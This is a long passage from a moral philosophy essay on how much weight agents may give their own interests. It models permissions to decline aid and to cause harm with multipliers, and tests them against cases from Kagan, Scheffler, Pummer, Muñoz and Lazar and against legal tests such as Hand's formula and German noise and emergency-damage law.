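A permissive factor also deals well with a case from Joe Horton. A building is collapsing with two people inside, and the agent can save nobody, or save either one or both at the loss of both arms. It seems permissible to save nobody but wrong to save only one, since saving the other as well would do him no further harm. In *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, Muñoz assigns a reason of 1 to saving nobody, 5 to saving one and 10 to saving both. Only saving nobody gets a prerogative, also of 10, because it spares the agent's arms. An option is obligatory only if the reason for it exceeds the sum of the reason and the prerogative for each alternative. The reason for saving both is 10, which is less than the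 total of 11 for saving nobody, so the agent may save nobody. But it is more than the 5 for saving one, so saving only one is wrong.

One could instead try to make morality less demanding by requiring only a good enough result, regardless of the sacrifice required to achieve it. This fails in Horton's case, because if saving nobody is good enough, saving one must be too. The approach can also demand a great deal. If good enough means two thirds of the most good one can do, a person who could save six people by dying would have to die if that were the only way to save at least four.

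### A constant or a rising multiplier

Scheffler's account multiplies the agent's own losses by the same number, whatever the agent stands to lose. Mulgan (1997), in *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory*, objected to this account and proposed a prerogative in which the weight of a cost is not proportional to its size. If the multiplier is 5, a person must give up his life to save six others, which many people will think too harsh. But if it is 30, he may leave someone with a pain 30 times as bad as the headache he would get by helping, and many will think that too lax.

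Tim Mulgan, Frances Kamm and Theron Pummer have therefore suggested that the agent's own good may carry more weight per unit when more of it is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the idea with a multiplier of 5 for a headache and 20 or 30 for the loss of one's legs or one's life. The table uses those multipliers and an intermediate one of 10, with illustrative sizes for the stakes.

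| What the agent would lose by helping | *b* | Largest *c* if *M* is always 10 | Rising *M* | Largest *c* with the rising *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No headache that day | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| An evening's work | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Both legs | 400 | 4,000 | 20 | 8,000 |
| Life | 1,000 | 10,000 | 30 | 30,000 |

If other people's lives are also worth 1,000 each, the agent must die if that would save eleven of them under the constant multiplier, or thirty-one under the rising one. Scheffler left open whether some sacrifices are so great that they can never be morally required, however much others stand to lose. Being tortured to death is a plausible candidate.

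If the multiplier rises with the size of the gain, the total cost an agent may impose depends on what counts as one act. Ten separate gains of 1 would each justify a cost of 5, or 50 in all, but treated as a single gain of 10 they would justify a cost of 100. With a constant multiplier of 10, the limit is 100 either way. Anyone who proposes a rising multiplier therefore has to say how to group acts, or agents will bundle their small gains together.

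Our judgments about money do not fit the rising pattern well. Kagan observes that most people think they need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Suppose the money is worth 5 to its owner and the life is worth 1,000. Then *M* must be at least 200 for a stake of 5, far above anything in the table. The common judgment may be wrong, as Peter Singer's best-known example suggests. A person who passes a pond where a child is drowning must wade in even if it ruins his clothes. Singer sees no morally important difference between that child and a distant child whom a donation would save.

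Others do see a difference. Imagine someone who passes the drowning child while hurrying to make a donation that will save two lives if it arrives in time. Many people think he must stop, though he will then save one life instead of two. If they are right, the duty to rescue the child is more than twice as strong, life for life, as the duty to give. The aid multiplier for emergencies would then be less than half the multiplier for charity. That reduces the conflict over the $10,000, but a multiplier of 200 for charity would still permit a great deal of neglect.

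### Many modest sacrifices

People may also refuse to pay the $10,000 because they expect to be asked again. There is usually only one child in the pond, but a donor who saves one person from famine can immediately save another. Suppose the agent loses 2 by meeting each request and someone else gains 30. If *M* is 10, he may refuse only when the other person would gain 20 or less, so he must help. After fifty requests he has lost 100, and the norm still requires him to meet the next one.

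If every act in a series fails the test by the same ratio, applying the norm to the whole series instead doesn't change the result. Fifty acts that each involve a loss of 2 and a benefit of 30 together involve a loss of 100 and a benefit of 1,500, so the ratio is still 15.

If there were a limit on the total sacrifice required of an agent, he would owe nothing more to anyone once he reached it, and could then walk past a drowning child to save a dollar. A quota of time has similar faults. Scheffler considered a rule under which people must produce the best results half the time and may do anything they like the rest of the time. He objected that it would split each person into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist, and would place no restraint on what the egoist did.

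Pummer instead lets the multiplier rise with what the agent has sacrificed over his life. Suppose it starts at 10 and goes up by 1 for every 4 units given up. Before the tenth request the agent has given up 18, so *M* is 14.5. He may refuse only if the benefit is 29 or less, and here it is 30, so he must still help. After the tenth he has given up 20, *M* is 15, and he may refuse the next request for 30. He must still save a drowning child at a cost of 2, because the benefit is 500 times the cost. The multiplier needs a ceiling so that an agent who has given up thousands of units must also save the child.

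In this approach, as the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Pummer's *The Rules of Rescue* describes it, permissions grow with both the past and future costs of the help people give over their lifetimes. Past selfishness could have the opposite effect. Someone who has repeatedly and wrongly refused to help may now have to help when the benefit is nine times the cost to them, even though a person with a better record could decline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry connects this to people who retire after working mostly for themselves and feel that they should give something back. Still, no amount of past selfishness would oblige a person to die for two strangers.

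Morality remains demanding even if the multiplier grows in this way. In *The rules of rescue* (2023), Pummer concludes that many of us must help at least as much over our lives as if we had been effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. An agent who applies the multiplier also has to decide which past costs count. Ana's ten evenings in the cellar count, but the evenings she spent on a hobby do not, however little she enjoyed them.

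### What could justify the extra weight

A common defence of looking after oneself, made by Henry Sidgwick and other consequentialists, is that people know far more about their own good, and that of their families, than about the good of distant strangers, so they often do most good close to home. If so, the benefit to strangers is smaller or less certain than it looked, and *c* should be lower. But this does not support a higher multiplier, because the agent's own gain still counts the same, unit for unit, as anyone else's. The argument therefore does not justify saving himself rather than two strangers.

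Scheffler's justification starts from the personal point of view, from which each person's own projects matter out of proportion to their impartial weight. A consequentialist can accept this, count the hardship of abandoning a project as a loss, and ask everyone to act so that as many people as possible succeed in their projects. Scheffler calls this the maximization strategy. In his own liberation strategy, morality reflects the independence of the personal point of view by letting people act on it, within limits. He claims only that this is one rational way to respond to what people are like, not that he has proved it better.

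Kagan objects that although people care more about their own projects, it does not follow that they may act accordingly, and he finds no explanation in Scheffler of why granting the permission would be a rational response. He adds that a limited prerogative only partly frees the personal point of view. Freeing it completely would be egoism, so defenders of a limit need a reason for setting it where they do. Scheffler concedes much of this point. His rationale does not settle what form the prerogative should take, including whether *M* should be 2 or 200, and it would not persuade an egoist to accept a limit.

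Kagan found similar gaps in two other defences. Nagel argued that a person's ambition to become a first-rate pianist gives that person a reason to practise but gives hardly anyone else a reason to help, whereas everyone has a reason to want a headache to stop. Kagan found no explanation of why chosen ambitions should differ from pain in this way. Heyd held that morality secures only the minimal conditions of cooperation. But society would survive even if people never saved lives they could save without sacrifice, so Heyd's standard would remove the duty to save them, which nearly everyone accepts. Kagan held that any justification must permit some self-preference but not all of it.

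Philosophers have offered several more:

- Fiona Woollard argues that our bodies, time and possessions would not really belong to us if we had to give them up whenever others would gain slightly more.
- Michael Slote and Seana Shiffrin value the freedom to choose among a wide range of permissible acts, which a duty always to do the best would remove.
- Kamm and Seth Lazar appeal to the moral status of persons. If people always had to do what most promotes the good, they would matter only as means to it.

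Woollard's argument supports a modest multiplier better than a large one. A norm with *M* at 1.5 would already let people keep what is theirs when others would gain only slightly more. Shiffrin's concern for freedom may affect what counts as a cost as well as how much weight it gets. Suppose two careers are equally pleasant and well paid, but one would do others a little more good. On the ordinary reckoning, *b* is 0 and the agent must take the more useful career. If losing control over the main course of one's life is itself a cost, *b* is above 0 and the agent may be free to choose the other.

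Garrett Cullity tried to show that a morality that never lets people give their own gain extra weight contradicts itself. He argued that if it is wrong to spend $1,000 on one's own pleasures instead of giving it away, it is also wrong for the recipients to spend it on theirs. But nobody can have a duty to help others act wrongly, so some spending on oneself must be permissible. Richard Arneson answered that a pleasure is still good for the person who has it, even if he should have spent the money differently. Poorer people will also benefit more from the $1,000 than the donor would, so the gift does more good whatever they buy.

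Kagan mentions two approaches that he thought might still work, though he was not sure anyone could defend either. One is that a general duty to promote the good would not motivate people in the way a genuine moral requirement must. The other is that commitments and close relationships are valuable, and people can have them only if morality allows some partiality. Neither approach has to lead to egoism, but defenders of either would need facts about human psychology to determine how large *M* should be.

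Some philosophers think a permission to favour oneself needs no deeper justification than the belief that strict impartiality asks too much. They have to set *M* by judgments about cases, and the least disputed judgments allow a wide range of values. If each life is worth 1,000, the judgment that nobody has to die for two strangers requires an *M* of at least 2. If the clothes ruined at the pond are worth 1, the duty to save the child requires an *M* below 1,000. Kagan is less willing to rely on such beliefs. He writes that if nobody can defend the belief that consequentialism demands too much, the belief may be mistaken, in which case *M* would be 1.

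## When the agent would cause the harm itself

We can use an aid multiplier, *M*, to decide whether Ana may leave her neighbour's pump running. Kagan objected in 1984 that Scheffler's prerogative applies the same test to the separate question of whether she may run her own machine. The formula compares the loss to others with the agent's gain, regardless of who causes the loss. In Kagan's example, a man kills his rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

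A man might keep $10,000 that would save a stranger, or he might kill his uncle to get $10,000. If the money is again worth 5 and a life 1,000, the ratio is 200 in both cases. Most people think that he may keep the money but may not kill for it. No single multiplier *M* gives both answers, because he must pay to save the stranger if *M* is below 200 and may kill his uncle if it is 200 or more.

A constraint against harming would rule out the killing, but Scheffler had rejected constraints because he found them paradoxical. A constraint against killing forbids killing one person even when that is the only way to stop other people from killing five. Scheffler could not find a good explanation of how it can be rational to forbid an act that would prevent a greater number of acts of the same kind. He wanted to keep the prerogative without accepting constraints, but Kagan's example suggests that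 this is impossible.

### Scheffler's reply

In a 1992 reply, Scheffler accepted that, other things equal, an agent who may allow a harm to avoid some cost may also inflict an equal harm to avoid an equal cost. But he argued that the costs are seldom equal. Saving people in a distant country from starvation takes money and time, whereas refraining from sending them poisoned food takes neither. If the agent gains nothing by the harm, *b* is 0 and no multiplier can justify the harm.

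He thought Kagan had confused money with wellbeing. The nephew who kills for $10,000 also suffers fear and shame, risks prison and perhaps ruins his character. If these effects are worth −50, his net gain is 5 − 50 = −45, and the killing fails the test however high *M* is. The man who keeps his own $10,000 may feel some guilt, but he suffers nothing comparable.

This reply depends heavily on the killer's psychology. A man who felt no remorse would escape much of the penalty, so the prerogative might forbid murder only to people with scruples. Scheffler answered that some penalties, such as prison, do not depend on remorse, and that a man's lack of qualms about a killing does not show that it is good for him. However, with a larger inheritance, the prerogative would permit the murder even for someone with a normal conscience. If the inheritance is worth 150 and the penalties are still 50,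 the nephew gains 100, and with *M* at 10 he is permitted to take a life worth 1,000.

Scheffler also argued that life would be far worse in a world where people routinely killed for profit than it is in ours, where people routinely fail to save strangers. But no single killing has those effects, and the prerogative applies to acts one at a time. Scheffler therefore considered applying it to rules instead. A rule against harming others for one's own gain might do enough good to outweigh what agents lose by obeying it, even when their losses get extra weight. He admitted that someone would still have to explain how to do this weighing.

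His simplest remedy was a "no-harm" prerogative, which lets agents favour themselves only if they harm no one. They may still cause harm when that has the best results overall. Suppose Edward's favourite option harms nobody and produces a total good of 50. He could instead harm someone and produce 70, or make a huge sacrifice and produce 100. He may choose the 50 or the 100, but not the 70.

Scheffler held this version in his doctoral dissertation but then dropped it, because any reason to treat selfish harming as worse than selfish neglect seemed to also support constraints in general. By 1992 he no longer found this objection decisive. Bans on harming are easier to teach and obey than duties to help, and they fit our ordinary sense of who is responsible for what. Those advantages could support a ban on selfish harming without showing that it is wrong to cause harm for the best overall result.

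Scheffler conceded that the original version's appalling implications are not enough reason to adopt the no-harm version. Constraints are just as appealing on that ground, and he had refused to accept them without a deeper rationale. The reply makes selfish harming harder to justify, but only its added ban rules such harming out, and Scheffler left open whether anyone can fully explain that ban.

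### How far below the aid multiplier?

Kagan's objection shows that a norm needs a harm multiplier, *H*, that is lower than *M*, but not how much lower. *H* need only be below 200 to protect the uncle from a nephew who gains 5, but it must be below 2 to stop someone from killing two strangers to save himself.

When there are only two options, Scheffler's no-harm version amounts to setting *H* at 1. A young man whose remaining life is worth 1,000 would then be permitted to throw an old man, whose remaining life is worth 900, out of a lifeboat that can carry only one of them. Anyone who rejects this must set *H* below 0.9 for killing. That means accepting a constraint, and with it the paradox that troubled Scheffler.

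We can work out a value for *H* by asking how much good it takes to justify a harm when all the good goes to other people. Let *r* be that amount for each unit of harm. If saving five lives is enough to justify one killing and saving four is not, *r* is 5. Now suppose the agent's own gain counts *M* times over, as it does against the duty to help. The agent may then cause the harm if

*M* × *b* ≥ *r* × *c*, which is the same as *c* ≤ (*M* / *r*) × *b*

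So *H* is *M* / *r*. In Kagan's example *r* is 1, because Scheffler's original prerogative has no stronger duty against harming than against failing to help. If *M* is 10 and *r* is 20, *H* is 0.5. But this formula holds only if a cost to the agent carries extra weight against a duty not to harm, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

### Can a cost to the agent justify harming?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands describes three positions, which we can call uniform, exclusive and selective.

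On the **uniform** view, a cost to the agent weighs against every duty in the same way. In the entry's example, a person may intentionally kill an innocent person only if this saves at least 100 others, and his permission to save his own life is as strong as a duty to save ten lives. His survival alone cannot justify the killing, because ten is less than 100. But it can make up a shortfall in the number of others saved, so saving 90 people is enough if he is one of them. The figure of 90 is exact if his life counts once, like everyone else's, and ten more times because it is his own (89 + 1 + 10 = 100). If it counts ten times in all, he must save 90 others besides himself.

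With *M* at 10 and *r* at 100, *H* is 0.1. Suppose again that a person's legs are worth 400 to him. He may let a stranger die rather than lose them, because the stranger's life is worth 1,000, which is less than 10 × 400. He may not kill a stranger to save them, because that would require an *H* of 2.5.

On the **exclusive** view, which the entry attributes to Judith Jarvis Thomson, Victor Tadros and Helen Frowe, the fact that a killing or a lie would benefit the agent in particular can never make it right. If a killing must save 100 people to be right, that number stays the same whether or not the agent is among them. His own gain counts no more than a stranger's, so *H* is 1 / *r*, or 0.01 in this case.

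Kagan asked what explains the difference. If a cost to the agent can outweigh the duty to save a life, it is odd that it has no force at all against the duty not to take one. Anyone who sets *M* above 1 has to answer this question, unlike W. D. Ross, who thought that people must do the most good they can whenever no other duty forbids it and gave the agent's own good no extra weight anywhere.

On the **selective** view, which the entry attributes to Jonathan Quong and Frances Kamm, a cost to the agent weighs against some duties not to harm but not others. Its supporters rely on cases like these:

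- Someone has thrown an innocent man off a cliff. He will crush the agent unless she vaporises him with a ray gun.
- A runaway trolley is heading for the agent. She can divert it onto a track where it will kill a bystander.
- The same trolley is heading for her, and she can stop it only by throwing a bystander in front of it as a shield.

Many people think she may vaporise the falling man, and some think she may divert the trolley. Hardly anyone thinks she may use the bystander as a shield. Yet in all three cases she saves one life by taking another, so *c* equals *b*, and she needs an *H* of at least 1.

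Thomson avoided giving the agent's life extra weight in the first case by arguing that the falling man has lost his right not to be killed. That is hard to accept, because he is not at fault and did not choose to be a threat. Many people also think that he may kill the agent to stop her from killing him, and that a third party may not help either of them. These judgments support self-preference, because if he had simply lost his right, it would be hard to see why he could fight back or why a third party could not help the agent.

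The selective view faces a stronger version of Kagan's demand for consistency, because it must explain why the agent's good has weight against the duty not to kill the man on the side track but not against the duty not to kill the man she would use as a shield. A common answer is that she intends the shield's death as a means but only foresees the death on the side track. But, as the encyclopedia entry notes, she also intends the falling man's death as a means to her own safety.

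Warren Quinn's distinction between harming people to remove an obstacle they present and harming them to profit from their presence sorts the cases better. The falling man is an obstacle because the agent would be safe without him, while she profits from the presence of the bystander she throws because she would otherwise die. This shows only that using the bystander is a more serious wrong, not that her own survival has no weight against it.

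A proponent of the uniform view can count using someone as more serious by giving it a higher *r*. The table is based on the assumption that *M* is 10 and that *r* is 5 for a death on the side track and 100 for the death of someone used as a shield.

| View | *H* for the side track | *H* for the shield | May she divert the trolley? | May she use the shield? | Lives the shield must save if hers is one |
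|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | 0.1 | yes | no | about 90 |
| Exclusive | 0.2 | 0.01 | no | no | 100 |
| Selective | 2 | 0.01 | yes | no | 100 |

The uniform and selective views agree when one life is at stake on each side. They disagree only when the case for causing the harm is already nearly strong enough and the agent's own survival would make it sufficient. Few people can be confident about whether 90 lives are enough to justify the harm if 100 would be. An author who adopts the uniform view therefore gives up almost nothing the selective view offers, and avoids its inconsistency.

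It still has a drawback. With *H* at 2 for deaths on the side track, the agent may divert the trolley to avoid any loss worth 500, only half the value of a life. If *r* were raised to 10, she could divert it only to save her own life, but a passer-by would then need to save ten people, rather than five, to be justified in diverting a trolley towards one.

### Side effects and self-defence

The doctrine of double effect treats a death that is a side effect, like the one on the side track, more leniently than a death the agent uses as a means. In its traditional form, the doctrine permits a harmful act only if the act is permissible in itself, the agent does not intend the harm, and the good effect is weighty enough to justify the harm. These conditions are definite enough that programmers have written software to check them.

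Most people who harm others for their own gain meet every condition except, perhaps, the requirement that the good effect be proportionate to the harm. The dyer who empties his vats into the stream is doing ordinary work, doesn't want to hurt the family downstream, and would earn just as much if they lived elsewhere. Whether he may do it therefore depends on whether his gain of 10 is proportionate to their loss of 20.

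The doctrine allows the good effect to be the agent's own, since Aquinas was discussing a man who defends his own life, but its conditions do not determine whether the agent may give that good extra weight. Without extra weight, a natural reading would set *H* at no more than 1 for side effects, and both the dyer and Ana would have to stop. Whoever writes a norm therefore has to find the multiplier for side effects elsewhere.

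In writing on self-defence, Jeff McMahan separates **narrow** proportionality, which limits the harm an agent may do to people who have made themselves liable to it, from **wide** proportionality, which limits the harm an agent may do to people who have not. An attacker is typically liable, and a bystander is not. David Rodin and others also use these terms.

Narrow proportionality can permit a defender to cause more harm than she prevents. Many people think that a woman may kill a man who is about to cut off her legs, though he loses 1,000 and she saves only 400 (a ratio of 2.5), or kill three men who are all trying to murder her (a ratio of 3). These ratios are little evidence of how far she may favour her own interests, because a passer-by may do the same on her behalf. The attackers' responsibility reduces the weight of their losses, which changes how we count *c*.

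In Seth Lazar's *Accommodating Options* (2019), a defender can save her life only by throwing a grenade at a culpable attacker, and the blast is likely to injure, but not kill, an innocent bystander. Lazar argues that if she is justified in throwing it, her survival has to count in the calculation, because it makes the outcome morally better. If the injury is worth 200, the ratio of the injury to her life is 0.2, so she needs no extra weight for her life. She may also choose not to throw the grenade, since the life at stake is hers to give up.

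Ana's neighbour and the family downstream have threatened nobody, so they are in the bystander's position. An agent who harms people like them in the course of ordinary business cannot justify the harm by the ratios we allow against an attacker.

Lazar also reports a strong presumption, in conventional morality and in every legal system, against killing another person to save oneself. In the English case of Dudley and Stephens, shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy to stay alive. The court rejected their plea of necessity and convicted them of murder, but they served only six months. Lazar thinks they clearly acted wrongly, but that their desperate circumstances largely excused them. If he is right, our sympathy for the sailors is no reason to raise *H*, because an excuse applies only to an act that was not permitted.

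### Why the permission might not extend to harming

The gap between *M* and *H* would be less puzzling if the permission to favour oneself came from something that covers only the agent's own life. Lazar's *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options* proposes testing arguments for the permission along these lines. Such an argument should not also permit people to harm others to avoid the same costs, and it is better if this limit is part of the argument itself.

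He thinks two familiar arguments fail the test. The first is that people may favour themselves because constantly serving others would leave no room for their own projects. That would also justify projects they can pursue only by harming others. The second is that people may favour themselves because human beings cannot care about strangers as much as about themselves. That would also excuse someone who cannot bring himself to respect another person's rights when his own life is at stake.

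Lazar himself argues from moral status. He holds that people matter unconditionally, not just to the extent that their wellbeing is at stake, so Ana may sometimes keep her evening. But her neighbour matters unconditionally too. If she thought a large enough gain to herself was sufficient to justify spoiling his night, she would be treating him as a mere site "for the realisation of value".

This supports a low *H* more than an *H* of 0. Lazar also holds that people can sometimes require one another to bear reasonable costs, and putting up with some noise from a neighbour might be one of them.

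In *From Rights to Prerogatives*, Muñoz looks for a single source for the permission and the constraint. A person may not throw someone else in front of a trolley to save five workers, and need not throw himself in front of it either. Muñoz thinks it would be a bizarre coincidence if these two facts were unrelated. He suggests that in both cases the person who would suffer the harm should decide, because everyone has a right not to be harmed, which he holds against himself as well as against other people.

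Suppose Amanda can save a stranger, Bert, only by letting her own arm be crushed. She can refuse by saying that it is her arm, just as she could refuse to crush a third person's arm by saying that it is his. Kagan considered a similar argument, that Amanda's right makes it wrong to crush her arm without her consent. But Muñoz points out that the sacrifice would then be wrong if she did not consent, whereas it is surely optional.

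He answers that Amanda's right against herself can never make the sacrifice wrong or give her a reason against it, because in deciding to make it she consents and so waives the right. If she decides not to make it, she keeps the right and can cite it to defend her refusal to anyone who demands her arm.

On this account, Kagan's nephew may keep his money because it is his, but this permission does not extend to murdering his uncle, because the same principle gives the uncle control over his own life. Similarly, Ana may give up her own night's sleep but not her neighbour's.

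Muñoz's account requires that people have rights against themselves, which many philosophers think impossible because nobody could be bound by an obligation that he can cancel at will. Muñoz replies that people often release themselves from obligations, as when a student avoids an exam by dropping the course. His account also makes some of the cases harder to explain, because if the permission comes only from the agent's rights over what is hers, she has nothing to weigh against the rights of the falling man or of the bystander on the side track. The account therefore fits the exclusive view best, and someone who thinks she may vaporise the falling man needs an additional reason.

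### Small lies, delays and noise

The case for a positive *H* is strongest where the harm is slight. With *H* at 0, a woman would not be allowed to stop her car in a narrow street to unload a wardrobe if the driver behind her would have to wait. Few people would object to her stopping, even if he lost slightly more by waiting than she gained. If he loses 3 and she gains 2, allowing her to stop requires an *H* of at least 1.5.

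If an author instead left such losses out by treating ordinary delays as part of the baseline, *c* would be 0 even if the woman stopped her car for no reason. With a positive *H*, she may cause the delay only when she gains something by it. This also accounts for the common feeling that a person may run a drill for an hour to put up shelves, but not out of boredom.

Lies are harder to judge. Suppose a guest who is tired of her host's dinners gets out of one by saying she has a cold. Being misled costs the host 1, *r* for a lie is 20, and *M* is 10. On the uniform view, *H* is 0.5, and a free evening worth 2 to her is enough to justify the lie. On the exclusive view, *H* is 0.05, and the evening would have to be worth 20. Many people tell such lies for much less, but that is only weak evidence that the lies are permissible.

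An *H* of 0.5 would be too high for lies that take something from the person deceived. If a poor seller hides a fault in a car, he may gain 10 while the rich buyer loses only 1. The ratio of loss to gain is 0.1, so a multiplier of 0.5 would permit the fraud. It would also permit picking the buyer's pocket if the gain and loss were the same. In both cases the agent profits by means of the other person's loss, which is not true when he makes noise or causes a delay. A norm with a positive *H* for nuisances therefore needs a separate multiplier, at or near 0, for cases where the agent gains what the victim loses.

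It also seems right for *H* to fall as the harm becomes more serious. An author might set it at 2 for a loss of up to 5, at 1 for a lost night's sleep and at 0.1 for a lasting injury. Ana's neighbour would lose a night's sleep, which is a loss of 30, so Ana may run the machine only if she gains at least 30 from it, and she gains only 10.

If *H* falls in this way, agents can benefit by splitting one large harm into many small ones. Suppose Ana runs a quieter machine that causes her neighbour a loss of 1 a night for thirty nights. With *H* at 2, she needs a gain of only 0.5 a night, or 15 in all. If we treat the month as a single loss of 30 and set *H* at 1, she needs a gain of 30. We should therefore add together all the losses that one project causes the same person before assigning a multiplier.

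## Less harmful alternatives, compensation and the tests used in law

So far Ana has had to choose between running her machine at full volume and leaving it off, and she has had no way to pay her neighbour for a bad night. In practice, an agent may have a less harmful way to get nearly the same gain, and the person who loses may receive compensation, but the ratio of cost to gain doesn't reflect either possibility.

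### The quieter setting

Suppose the machine has a quieter setting. It works more slowly, so Ana gains 8 instead of 10, but her neighbour loses only 6 instead of 30.

| Comparison | Extra gain to Ana | Extra cost to her neighbour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet instead of off | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Loud instead of off | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| Loud instead of quiet | 2 | 24 | 12 |

With *H* at 5, the loud setting passes when we compare it with leaving the machine off, because 30 is less than 5 × 10, but fails against the quiet setting, because 24 is more than 5 × 2. The simple norm permits the loud setting because it counts all 10 units of Ana's gain, even though she could have had 8 of them at a quarter of the volume or less.

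A necessity check corrects the mistake. Let *b′* and *c′* be the gain and cost of an alternative. The agent may act only if, for every less harmful alternative open to it,

*c* − *c′* ≤ *H* × (*b* − *b′*)

Doing nothing is one of the alternatives, with *b′* and *c′* both equal to 0, so this condition includes the original norm. Scheffler's prerogative, which compares an act with every better outcome, is similar.

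The check can also reveal an act the agent may perform. When *H* is 1 for a lost night's sleep, Ana may not use the loud setting, but she may use the quiet one, since 6 is less than 8. An author who considered only the loud setting would have forbidden her to work at all.

If an alternative gives the agent the same gain, the agent must take it even if it avoids only a little harm. If it gives much less, the agent may be free to refuse it. Suppose the quiet setting were so slow that Ana gained only 1 from it, while her neighbour lost 0.5. The loud setting would then add 9 to her gain and 29.5 to his loss, a ratio of about 3.3, so she could use it if *H* were 5. Some people prefer a stricter check that always requires the least harmful means. This check works only if someone has already decided which end the agent is entitled to reach, because otherwise the least harmful option is to leave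 the machine off.

The verdict depends on which alternatives exist. With *H* at 12, the loud setting just passes against the quiet one. If there is also a medium setting with a gain of 9 and a cost of 14, the loud setting fails, because it costs the neighbour 16 more than the medium one and gains Ana only 1 more. Agents therefore have a motive to avoid looking for alternatives, or to buy a machine that has none. An author can prevent this by counting every alternative that the agent could have found with reasonable effort, and subtracting that effort from the alternative's gain. If Ana would need an hour with the manual to find the quiet setting, and the hour is worth 1 to her, the quiet setting's gain is 7 and the ratio for the loud setting is 24 to 3, or 8.

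German law applies a check of this kind to noise between neighbouring properties. Under section 906 of the Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, an owner must put up with noise that disturbs the use of the property only slightly, which normally means noise within the official limits. The owner must also put up with worse noise if it comes from a use that is customary in the area and no measure that such users could reasonably afford would prevent it. If Ana and her neighbour owned adjoining houses, and the quiet setting reduced the noise to a slight disturbance, she could not rely on the second rule to run the machine loudly. The section refers to what users "of this kind" can afford, so a household cannot excuse its noise by being short of money.

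### Abuse of right

A landowner usually needs no justification for building a wall on his own land, even if it darkens the garden next door. The doctrine of abuse of right limits how people may use rights they undoubtedly have. Section 226 of the German code, a very narrow version of the doctrine, forbids exercising a right only if the "only possible purpose" is to damage someone else. If the wall also shelters the builder's vegetables from the wind, *b* is above 0 and the section does not apply, however large *c* is. In effect, *H* has no limit. The section does not even cover every case in which *b* is 0. Ana gains nothing from a machine she has forgotten to switch off, but running it could have a purpose other than disturbing her neighbour.

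Article 3:13 of the Dutch Civil Code goes further and gives three examples of abuse of a power (Staatsblad, 1991). The first two are using a power only to harm another person and using it for a purpose other than the one for which the law granted it. The third, a proportionality norm, applies when a person's interest in using the power is so disproportionate to the interest harmed that he could not reasonably have decided to use it.

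This gives *H* a limit, though probably one above 1, because a court asks whether the harm exceeds the gain by so much that no reasonable person would have gone ahead. *Abuse of enforcement powers*, a guide by the law firm Law & More, applies the article to creditors, who can freeze a debtor's bank account, attach wages or have a home sold. Selling a family's home to recover 300 euros would plausibly be abuse, especially if the creditor could get the money from the debtor's wages. Under the article, some powers by their nature cannot be abused, and for those *H* again has no limit.

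Other countries have set different limits. According to Max-EuP 2012's *Abuse of Law*, an encyclopedia entry on European private law, the Swiss Civil Code of 1912 condemns any "obvious abuse" of law and became a model for later codes. Italian legislators declined to copy it in 1942 and prohibited only the vexatious use of property rights.

### Damaging property to avert a danger

Sections 228 and 904 of the German Civil Code let people damage someone else's property in an emergency, but with nearly opposite limits. Section 228 applies when the property is the source of the danger, as when a neighbour's burning shed threatens Ana's house. She may pull the shed down if this is necessary and the damage is "not out of proportion to the danger". Section 904 applies to property unconnected with the danger, such as a fence that she breaks up to hold back a flood. The owner must allow this only if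 it is necessary and the threatened damage is disproportionately great compared with the owner's loss.

Here *b* is the damage averted and *c* is the damage to the owner's property. Neither section gives a figure, so suppose that one loss is disproportionate to another when it is more than 3 times as large. Ana may then do damage of up to 90 to avert a loss of 30 from the fire (section 228), but just under 10 to avert the same loss from the flood (section 904). If disproportion begins at a ratio of *d*, *H* is *d* under section 228 and about 1 / *d* under section 904. Courts need not use the same *d* for both sections.

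A passer-by could pull down the shed on the same terms as Ana, so the high multiplier in section 228 is not evidence that people may favour themselves. Nor are the high ratios allowed against an attacker. Section 904 sets no condition on whom the danger must threaten, so it resembles the exclusive view of harming, with *H* well below 1.

### Precautions

People also harm others by skipping a precaution to save themselves trouble. In such cases *b* is the trouble saved, and *c* is the harm the precaution would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm.

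The American judge Learned Hand put the comparison into algebra in the Second Circuit's *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947). In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose from a pier in New York after two men from a tug carelessly readjusted her lines. A tanker's propeller made a hole in her, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the bargee, the man in charge of her, had gone ashore 21 hours before she broke loose.

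Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is liable if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. For example, if it costs 50 to keep a man aboard and there is a 1 per cent chance of an injury of 10,000, then *P* × *L* is 100 and an owner who doesn't spend the 50 is liable. Since *B* corresponds to *b* and *P* × *L* to *c*, the owner may omit the precaution only if *c* ≤ *b*, which is an *H* of 1 and favours neither side.

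The formula includes a necessity check if we apply it to one precaution at a time. If Ana turned her machine from loud to quiet, she would give up 2 and spare her neighbour a certain loss of 24, so she must do it. If she then turned it off, she would give up another 8 to spare him 6, so she need not.

Hand's decision was much narrower than his formula. He put no figures into the formula, and he accepted that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He left open whether a bargee had to be aboard at night and held only that this one, who had no excuse for his absence, should have been there during working hours in daylight. The barge's owner, which was the party claiming damages, recovered in full for the hole but had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

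English law demanded more of mine owners. A miner's widow brought *Edwards v National Coal Board* under the Coal Mines Act of 1911, and the Court of Appeal decided it in 1949. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the owner had an absolute duty to secure the roof and sides of every road in the mine that people travelled along. He could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner had to show a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice.

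Under this test, *b* must be much larger than *c*. If "gross" means tenfold, *H* is 0.1, and an owner who saves 500 by leaving a roof without props may impose an expected loss of at most 50. Under Hand's formula the limit would be 500. The burden of proof also favours the miners, because an owner who cannot show how small the risk is must take the precaution. A contributor to the online discussion *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949* reports that the House of Lords dropped the word "grossly" in a similar case in 1954, which would bring *H* closer to 1.

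| Rule | The agent may act if | *H* | Must the agent pay for a permitted harm? |
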